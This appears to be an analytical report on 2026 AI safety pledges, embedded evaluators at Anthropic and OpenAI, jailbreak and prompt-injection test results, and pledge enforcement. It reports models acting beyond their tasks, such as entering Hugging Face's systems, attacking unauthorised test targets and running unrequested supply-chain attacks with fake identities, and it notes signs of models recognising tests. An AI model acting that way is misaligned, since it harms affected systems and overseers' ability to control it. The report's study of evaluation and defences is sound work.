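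Even narrow redactions can remove evidence needed to judge a conclusion. METR spent several months studying how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research was probably responsible for most of the change. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone were also consistent with a different reading, in which progress had jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise continued at its old pace. Data on unreleased models, which only Anthropic could have supplied, made that reading hard to sustain.

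But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz reports that these included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of something that more AI researchers could not replace. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This may be the most important claim in the study, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind it. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons for the redactions, and the public is still better off with METR's judgement than with only Anthropic's.

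### OpenAI's four projects

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a separate task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would receive some of the resources its researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". OpenAI thus decided access by what each task required, whereas Anthropic began with everything its own risk teams can see and listed exceptions.

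Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms for this kind of access. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the means of controlling them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would detect it. OpenAI will supply relevant code, data and training results, and let the team query intermediate versions of models.

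The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad for the company. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

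Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind the reports' conclusions, but cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement.

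The rule on what employees say is stricter. Apollo can publish information from discussions with them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in January, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would need OpenAI to formally attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the engineer's claim.

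There is a case for this rule, because employees can be mistaken about systems they do not run, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. But the rule also makes it harder for evaluators to use the evidence they most need from people, a first hint of a problem that nobody has written down.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can sample versions of the model from different stages of the run and read monitoring records, and it will set its own priorities within those limits. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be less extensive than METR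 had proposed in October. Ideally, METR had wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to assess OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, many records from earlier training and tests, and raw chains of thought. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to publish what further access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can say publicly if they meaningfully affected its conclusions.

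However, Transluce may not publish any results on internal-only models. The ban would cover a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face incident, so Transluce could not tell the public if it found that such a model had deceived its overseers. The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question the company's managers. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

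Goodfire studies how models compute their answers. Its staff will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is in a poor position to judge those models for the public because it helps to debug them.

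| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, with listed exceptions | Material for four agreed questions | A few models, selected tests and past records |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
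| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with a special rule on employees' statements | No results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR may criticise | Confidential information, with limits Apollo may explain | Non-public information, with effects Transluce may disclose |

### Have they kept the September promise?

Anthropic has largely kept its promise to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's, at least for METR. The excluded categories are real restrictions, since details of a model's architecture, for example, could help an evaluator judge how much of its reasoning appears in text that a monitor can read. But ordinary employees do not see everything either, and Anthropic has accepted a public critic inside its offices whom it cannot silence. The promise would look weaker if METR remained the only organisation to receive these terms.

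OpenAI has not yet kept Sam Altman's promise to match it. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where colleagues discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Without access to Slack, evaluators could miss warnings that only some staff have seen, like those in May.

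OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, argued that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging important safety claims.

Ahmad's argument is a fair defence of the programme, since an evaluator who knows exactly which claim to test may learn more from the right training records than from a year of informal conversations with staff. But it does not show that OpenAI has done what Altman promised, because a company that chooses the claims, records and interviewees also decides what goes unexamined. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a truly independent investigation would not give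 OpenAI the final say over so much of what assessors examine.

The programme fits OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord better than its September commitment. The Accord requires an external auditor or evaluator but not an employee's access. OpenAI said the programme supports its Accord commitments, and Mowshowitz considers it plausible that the programme satisfies them. He also welcomes OpenAI's choice of credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act, but he insists that the September commitment remains unmet. Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI can continue to describe its projects as a first phase. The broader assessment it plans with Transluce for early 2027 will be an early test of whether that description is accurate.

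Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not make the September promise, but they did sign the Accord, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* noted. They have therefore committed to having an external auditor or evaluator by the end of December. Google DeepMind and xAI have also agreed to testing by CAISI. The announcements and press coverage of the two embedded programmes do not mention an embedded evaluator at any of the four.

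### Who pays, and who chooses?

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason not to upset that developer. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This funding should let METR turn down a developer that offers bad terms, provided the money does not come from people with a stake in that developer's success.

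Companies can also pay evaluators in less visible ways, such as with credits for the computing power that experiments need. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR once acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had "provided compute credits to support evaluation research". Credits are less tempting than cash because people can't spend them on themselves, but an evaluator that relied on them could still lose much of its research budget by annoying a donor.

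An evaluator with ample funding of its own still needs the developer's permission to work inside the company. Experts told Reuters that they were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has good reason to keep out a rival's spy, but it could use the same power to exclude a researcher known for asking difficult questions. Even a few refusals might discourage other evaluators from criticizing the developer.

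Commercial ties make this worse. Anthropic's four conditions for evaluators of frontier models, as Infobae relays them, are expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the independence condition. According to The Information, as Mowshowitz relays it, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but readers of its findings will find it hard to ignore the two companies' interest in each other.

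Evaluators and developers also come from a small community. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that apparently received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. The connection is indirect, predates METR's existence as a separate organisation and doesn't show that anyone influenced a finding, but it illustrates why evaluators should publish their ties. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which could also discourage evaluators from using an assessment to seek a job with the developer.

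### Too few people, and some who may not talk

Six people can read only a small part of what a frontier developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Responding to Anthropic's comparison of METR with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, he noted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week.

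The investigation of the Hugging Face incident somewhat supports Krell's complaint. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days at OpenAI and were invited back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones reported.

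More staff would help, but evaluators also become more attractive to thieves as they learn more secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers' concerns about leaks through evaluators are therefore at least partly legitimate, and an evaluator that wants the same access as an employee will need security close to the developer's own.

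Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak. Before announcing its programme, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in circumstances that are still disputed. They later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. In November he called Altman's promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise".

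*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by someone who helps AI whistleblowers, cites the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous. They do not prove that OpenAI punished anyone for helping evaluators, because a company may dismiss people for reasons unconnected with their views. But the remaining staff do not know the reason for certain either, and an engineer who has seen a well-informed colleague lose his job may say less to Apollo, especially in a conversation OpenAI has arranged. An outside evaluator can reduce that risk if employees may approach it privately and the contract protects them when they do. Apollo's terms do the opposite for employees who are not on the approved list.

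### Is METR a meaningful check?

SE Gyges asked in the title of an essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* There are reasons to doubt this, since Anthropic chose METR, controls its access and can redact its evidence. METR has also repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which could mean that the models were safe or that METR was too lenient.

The best reply is that METR has published things a compliant reviewer would have left out. It told readers that Anthropic's evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked parts of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its study of research at Anthropic reported a speed-up that METR's team had not expected, according to Mowshowitz. The finding caused considerable alarm about the industry.

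METR has therefore proved useful for checking Anthropic's claims, but it has much less power over what Anthropic does. Nothing in the published terms lets METR delay a training run, stop a release or make Anthropic follow a recommendation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Anthropic could give METR's findings more weight by promising to answer each serious one in writing before it releases the model. Outsiders could then see whether Anthropic had changed its plans, or at least read its reasons for going ahead.

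## Are the models measurably harder to attack?

In most published tests, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to attack than the ones they replaced, sometimes by a wide margin. Skilled attackers still succeed, and protection varies widely between developers and between kinds of harm. Most 2026 figures come from the developers' own system cards, and nobody has shown that a pledge caused the improvement.

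### Three measures of resistance

The simplest measure is the attack success rate per attempt. If testers make 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed, the rate is 2%. This is roughly the risk to someone whose AI assistant opens one malicious web page. A patient attacker can keep trying, so testers also measure success within k attempts, the share of cases in which at least one attempt works. A third measure is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak.

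A formula connects the first two. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A developer could truthfully advertise that its model stops 99% of attacks, yet someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting past it at least once.

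The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't change the next one's chance of success. Real attackers may learn from their failures and do better than the formula predicts. They may also do worse, because an attacker whose methods don't work on a particular target gains nothing by repeating them.

Published prompt injection results for four of Anthropic's models can be used to check the assumption. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The predictions come from applying the formula to the rate for one attempt.

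| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts, probably because the tests mix easy and hard targets. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 10% of attempts against half the scenarios and never succeeds against the other half. The average rate is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts, but the attacker can never succeed in more than half the scenarios. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists an attacker who keeps trying, and developers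 should publish success rates for several numbers of attempts.

If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would withstand 300 attempts about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At a 1% rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, after n failures and no successes, testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

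The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of Anthropic's 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. That bound assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of what people do online and that real attackers will use the methods Anthropic tried.

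### How long do experts need?

The best evidence that some safeguards improved before 2026 comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Its expert got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

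The safeguards delayed the expert, but the two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers to forbidden requests were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle for a casual attacker, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its expert, but it is only a minor one for a state or a well-funded criminal group.

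The fortyfold increase also comes from only two models, which AISI does not name. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on other recent models. Models whose developers publish the weights are especially hard to protect, since users can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse and switch off any filters around it. The developer can't repair downloaded copies.

The time an expert needs to break a model is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it depends on the expert. A team that has broken ten models will probably break the eleventh faster, even if that model's safeguards are no worse. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can break the model in minutes until the developer fixes it. A tester who reports the time should therefore also report what the attackers already knew.

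Later, in 2026, AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5. This is close to the time for the better-protected model in the biology comparison, which suggests that at least one developer has extended strong protection beyond biology. But the two tests covered different harms, so their results can't show whether safeguards in general became stronger or weaker over that period.

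AISI checked whether more capable models are better at recognising attacks, using attacks from a large public competition that it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how participants competed for cash on Gray Swan's online platform by attacking AI agents in realistic settings. In one example, an attacker got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

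AISI compared the models' average resistance to these attacks with their scores on a difficult science test and found almost no relationship. The R² was 0.097, so differences in score accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into its defences. A pledge that made companies try harder could therefore make their models harder to attack.

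### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models for the tests, so the results reflect the models more than the products.

In one jailbreak test, OpenAI (2025) put 60 forbidden questions to the models in about 20 altered versions each, for a total of roughly 1,200 prompts. It scored each model on the most harmful tenth of the results. Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which all reason before they answer, generally resisted the attacks, although each failed a few times. OpenAI's older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason first, failed more often.

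The Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader, which tended to fail answers that steered the user towards something harmless instead of bluntly refusing. The Claude models gave such answers more often.

These grading mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 12 of 1,200 prompts, a true failure rate of 1%, and the grader wrongly marks 2% of the 1,188 safe answers as harmful. That adds about 24 false failures to the 12 real ones, so the published rate is 3%. If the model failed half the time, the same grader would raise the rate by only one percentage point.

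Testers can reduce grading errors by checking each apparent success again. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an outside study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in which researchers tried four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and had every apparent success independently judged again. This second check removes false alarms, but it doesn't catch harmful answers that the first grader passed as safe.

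OpenAI also tested whether users could talk a model out of following its developer's instructions. The Claude models did better than o3, but OpenAI's red-teamers had found the attacks by working on particular OpenAI models and then reused them word for word on Anthropic's. Attacks found by working on Claude might have reversed the result.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's half of the exercise. That half concentrated on models' own tendencies, such as flattering users or trying to preserve themselves, and on their willingness to support misuse, more than on their resistance to attack. The exercise showed that rivals can test each other's models, but it could not produce a ranking. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from it.

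### Old attacks and new ones

A fixed list of attacks is easy to run and lets testers repeat exactly the same test. But a developer can train a model on the list or on very similar attacks, and attackers can try other methods. A model that refuses every attack from last year's list may therefore be much weaker against people who adapt.

Tests that use only known attacks can miss weaknesses that new attacks expose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), no previously reported cyber jailbreak got the model and its safeguards to produce a qualifying exploit in OpenAI's benchmark, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found further jailbreaks that did obtain help with developing exploits. It then added defences against them and continued testing.

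A fixed list can also exaggerate progress from one model to the next. Two models might each be vulnerable to 100 of 1,000 possible attacks, with 40 in common. If a tester builds the list from the 100 attacks that beat the older model, the older model will fail on all 100 and the newer one on only 40, even though the two are equally resistant overall.

OpenAI's test method is one reason to be cautious about Astra's most impressive results. OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts to get past its earlier models, then measured how often each model refused to help. It tested the models without the filters it uses in its products.

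| Kind of request | GPT-5.5 refused | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are to be expected, since it designed the prompts to beat them. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how badly those models would do against ordinary attackers. But as a sensible check, half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so memorising familiar attacks would not have been enough to score above 90%.

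Astra also improved on its predecessors in a harder test, in which attackers adapted to the model's answers over several turns. A model passed at a given budget only if it avoided unsafe help in every attempt. These attackers differed considerably from the ones in Astra's training. This result is better evidence of real progress than the results in the table.

SecureBio, an outside organization, also tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a smaller improvement than in OpenAI's own biology tests. It also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3%, down from 99%, so scientists with legitimate questions were more likely to be refused. A model that refused every request would have perfect resistance, so resistance figures should always appear beside figures for harmless requests.

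Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable, and found none. Their failure is more reassuring because they had more information than ordinary users, including which safeguard had blocked each attempt. But OpenAI does not say how long they spent, so readers cannot compare this result with AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5.

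OpenAI is more specific about its own effort, reporting that one part of its automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on an A100, a widely used AI chip, or its equivalent. A single chip would need about 23 years to do that much work. The amount of computing is impressive, but it does not measure how well the model resists attack.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models that OpenAI released on 22 September, refused 81.3% and 73.0% of the severe biology attacks, compared with 98.2% for Astra. The later version of the White House commitments would not cover either model, because it leaves out models weaker than the company's flagship. The models outside the pledge may therefore be easier to jailbreak than those it covers.

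### Prompt injection in 2026

The closest thing to a comparison across companies is on prompt injection, where Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results from tests by Gray Swan. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the benchmark used for Anthropic's results had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and that Gray Swan, Anthropic, AISI and CAISI developed it together. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly.

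On this test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rates for other companies' models were much higher, at 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Schneier on Security. Sol's rate was only slightly lower than GPT-5.5's 20.8%, so a new generation does not always bring much progress.

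OpenAI's system card for Astra gives an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol. Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI's figures come from a different set of 1,810 attacks. Sol scored 20.0% on the set used for Opus 5 and 27.0% on OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's set is harder to resist. If success rates rose in the same proportion for every model, Opus 5 would score about 2.7% on OpenAI's set, still lower than Astra. But the added attacks might suit one model's weaknesses more than another's, and only a test of both models on the same set would show which is harder to attack.

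OpenAI also tested Astra with its own automated attackers. Their success rate on indirect injection attempts fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about eighteenfold, compared with only about threefold in Gray Swan's test. Some of the difference arises because OpenAI's rate is per attempt, while Gray Swan's is for success within 15 attempts. OpenAI also trained Astra against the same general kind of automated attacker that it used in its own test, which probably explains some of the difference too.

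How easily a model can be attacked can depend as much on where it is used as on the model itself. According to VentureBeat, 200 prompt injection attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that read only the coding result could badly underestimate the risk of letting the model use a desktop computer.

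Safeguards made a much larger difference in the browser. According to system card figures that VentureBeat reproduced, attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The model itself had improved on Sonnet 4.6, whose rate without safeguards was 50.7%, but most of the protection came from the safeguards. Anthropic found something similar for harmful requests to Opus 5, which handled them better on Claude's website, where it receives safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them. A business that builds its own product on a model needs to know which of these results applies to it.

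Companies also measure different things. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reported attack campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published a prompt injection score on known attacks against connectors, which link a model to other services. OpenAI had retired that test by the time it released Astra, because recent models scored too well for it to be informative. These choices are often reasonable, but they leave outsiders without the consistent series of figures they would need to follow progress.

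### What models do when nobody attacks them

A model may also take harmful actions without anyone trying to make it do so, as OpenAI's models did when they entered Hugging Face's systems. Even a model that is very hard to jailbreak may do this, so robustness to attack and unprompted behavior need separate tests.

OpenAI designed one such test after the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and left an easier, unauthorised target in the surrounding test system. At its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the unauthorised target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for Sol in what appears to be the same test, and in an updated version, Sol's attempts were at 59.6%. The rate evidently depends on the settings, but the gap between the models is far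 too large for the settings to explain.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous hacking activity, switched off. In September 2026, it found that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Forkast reported that Astra wrote malicious code and created fake identities in the simulation.

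Astra therefore looks much better than Sol in one test and much worse in the other. This may be because AISI counted completed attacks, which require both a tendency to attack and the skill to succeed. As an invented example, suppose Sol began an attack in 40% of runs and completed one in six of those attacks, while Astra began one in 32% of runs and completed nine in ten. Sol would complete attacks in about 7% of runs and Astra in about 29%, even though Astra started fewer. Alternatively, Astra may have been more inclined to attack in AISI's scenario. Publishing the rate of attempted attacks as well as completed ones would help to separate the two explanations.

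The result shows that OpenAI's zero can't be read as general good behaviour. OpenAI similarly warns that its test involved only two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks. The 29.2% figure doesn't measure the risk of such an attack for Astra's customers, since AISI had switched off important safeguards and the simulation may have been unusually likely to prompt one.

A model that recognises a test could also behave better than it would elsewhere. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Jailbreak tests are less affected, because a successful attack yields harmful help even if the model suspected a test. But this awareness weakens every reassuring result about how a model behaves unprompted.

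### Did the pledges make a difference?

The pledges rarely specify how well a model must resist attack, so the figures above cannot show whether a company kept its promise to red-team. They can show whether models became safer while the pledges were in force, but not whether the pledges were the reason.

Comparing companies gives little evidence that the pledges have a strong effect. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, yet prompt injection succeeded eight to ten times as often against Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as against Anthropic's Opus 5, so something other than the pledges must explain most of the difference. The White House Accord cannot explain the gains of Opus 5 or Astra, because both models came out before the companies signed it on 29 September.

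Developers have other reasons to improve. Customers are unlikely to trust an agent with their email or bank account if any web page can take it over. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident publicly embarrassed the company. New training methods and filters also gave developers defences they did not have in 2023.

The case for an indirect effect is stronger. The companies promised to let outsiders attack their models, and AISI has worked with them to find and fix weaknesses. If AISI found a jailbreak only because a pledge had given it access, and the developer then fixed the safeguard, the pledge contributed to the improvement. The developer and AISI could show this without describing the attacks, by publishing how many serious weaknesses the testing found, how many the developer fixed, and how many fixes withstood a new attack.

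AISI found that protection against biological misuse improved most, which also fits this explanation because the 2023 commitments listed biological risk among the areas that deserved significant attention. But the same list included hacking, and AISI saw much less progress outside biology in 2025. AISI also suggests a technical reason. Few people have a legitimate use for the most dangerous biological help, so a developer can block it without annoying many customers. Hacking techniques are useful to defenders too, so strict limits would block more legitimate work. Success in biology is therefore a poor predictor of success in other areas.

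To find out whether a pledge had an effect, testers would need to attack signatories' and other companies' models before and after the pledge, using the same protocol and budget. Suppose attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 20% to 8% for signatories and from 22% to 14% for the others. Since the others also improved by 8 percentage points, at most 4 points of the signatories' 12-point improvement would be evidence of an effect.

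Even those 4 points might have another cause. Companies choose whether to sign, and a company that already planned to strengthen its safeguards has less to lose by promising to do so. Several rounds of tests before the pledge would show whether signatories were already improving faster. It is also hard to find similar companies for comparison, because there are few frontier developers and so many of them signed the early pledges. The Accord is easier to study in this respect because Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it.

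The tests should also measure what the signatories promised. The Accord does not mention jailbreaks, so a fall in successful jailbreaks of its signatories' models would be weak evidence that it worked. A fall in attempts to leave a test environment, or in successful attempts, would be much more relevant.

Under the same protocol, attackers of similar skill should have the same hours, tools and access in each round, but they should write new attacks so that developers cannot prepare by training on the old ones. They should also attack the same unchanged older model in every round. If breaking that model took seven hours in the first round and three in the second, the attackers would have improved, and the testers could take this into account when judging newer models.

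The number of attempts matters more as success rates fall. Testers would need roughly 1,100 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated attempts on the same scenario are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher. A demonstration with a few dozen attacks could easily miss a halving of the success rate, or appear to show one that had not happened.

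AISI and CAISI are the obvious organisations to run such a comparison, since both already test several developers' models. For the Accord, they would ideally take the first measurement before 31 January 2027, when the companies' minimum internal standards are due. Testers can return to an older model if the developer keeps it available, but they can't easily reconstruct the company's earlier test environments and monitoring.

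## What happens when a pledge is missed or withdrawn?

A company that misses or withdraws a pledge usually loses some trust, and perhaps some staff, but pays no fine. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause dangerous development, and OpenAI reportedly never delivered the computing power it had promised for safety research. Neither company is known to have paid a penalty. That may change, because consumer law forbids misleading claims about testing, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have turned parts of the pledges into legal requirements.

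### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of danger to a set of safeguards. Under the March 2025 version, if a model needed stronger protection against criminals and terrorists than Anthropic could provide at once, the company would first try temporary measures that were just as strong, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the danger was theft. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

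A footnote weakened all of this by allowing Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to reach one of the danger levels without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
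|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
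| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not cover a situation that Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months from such a model, and one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful.

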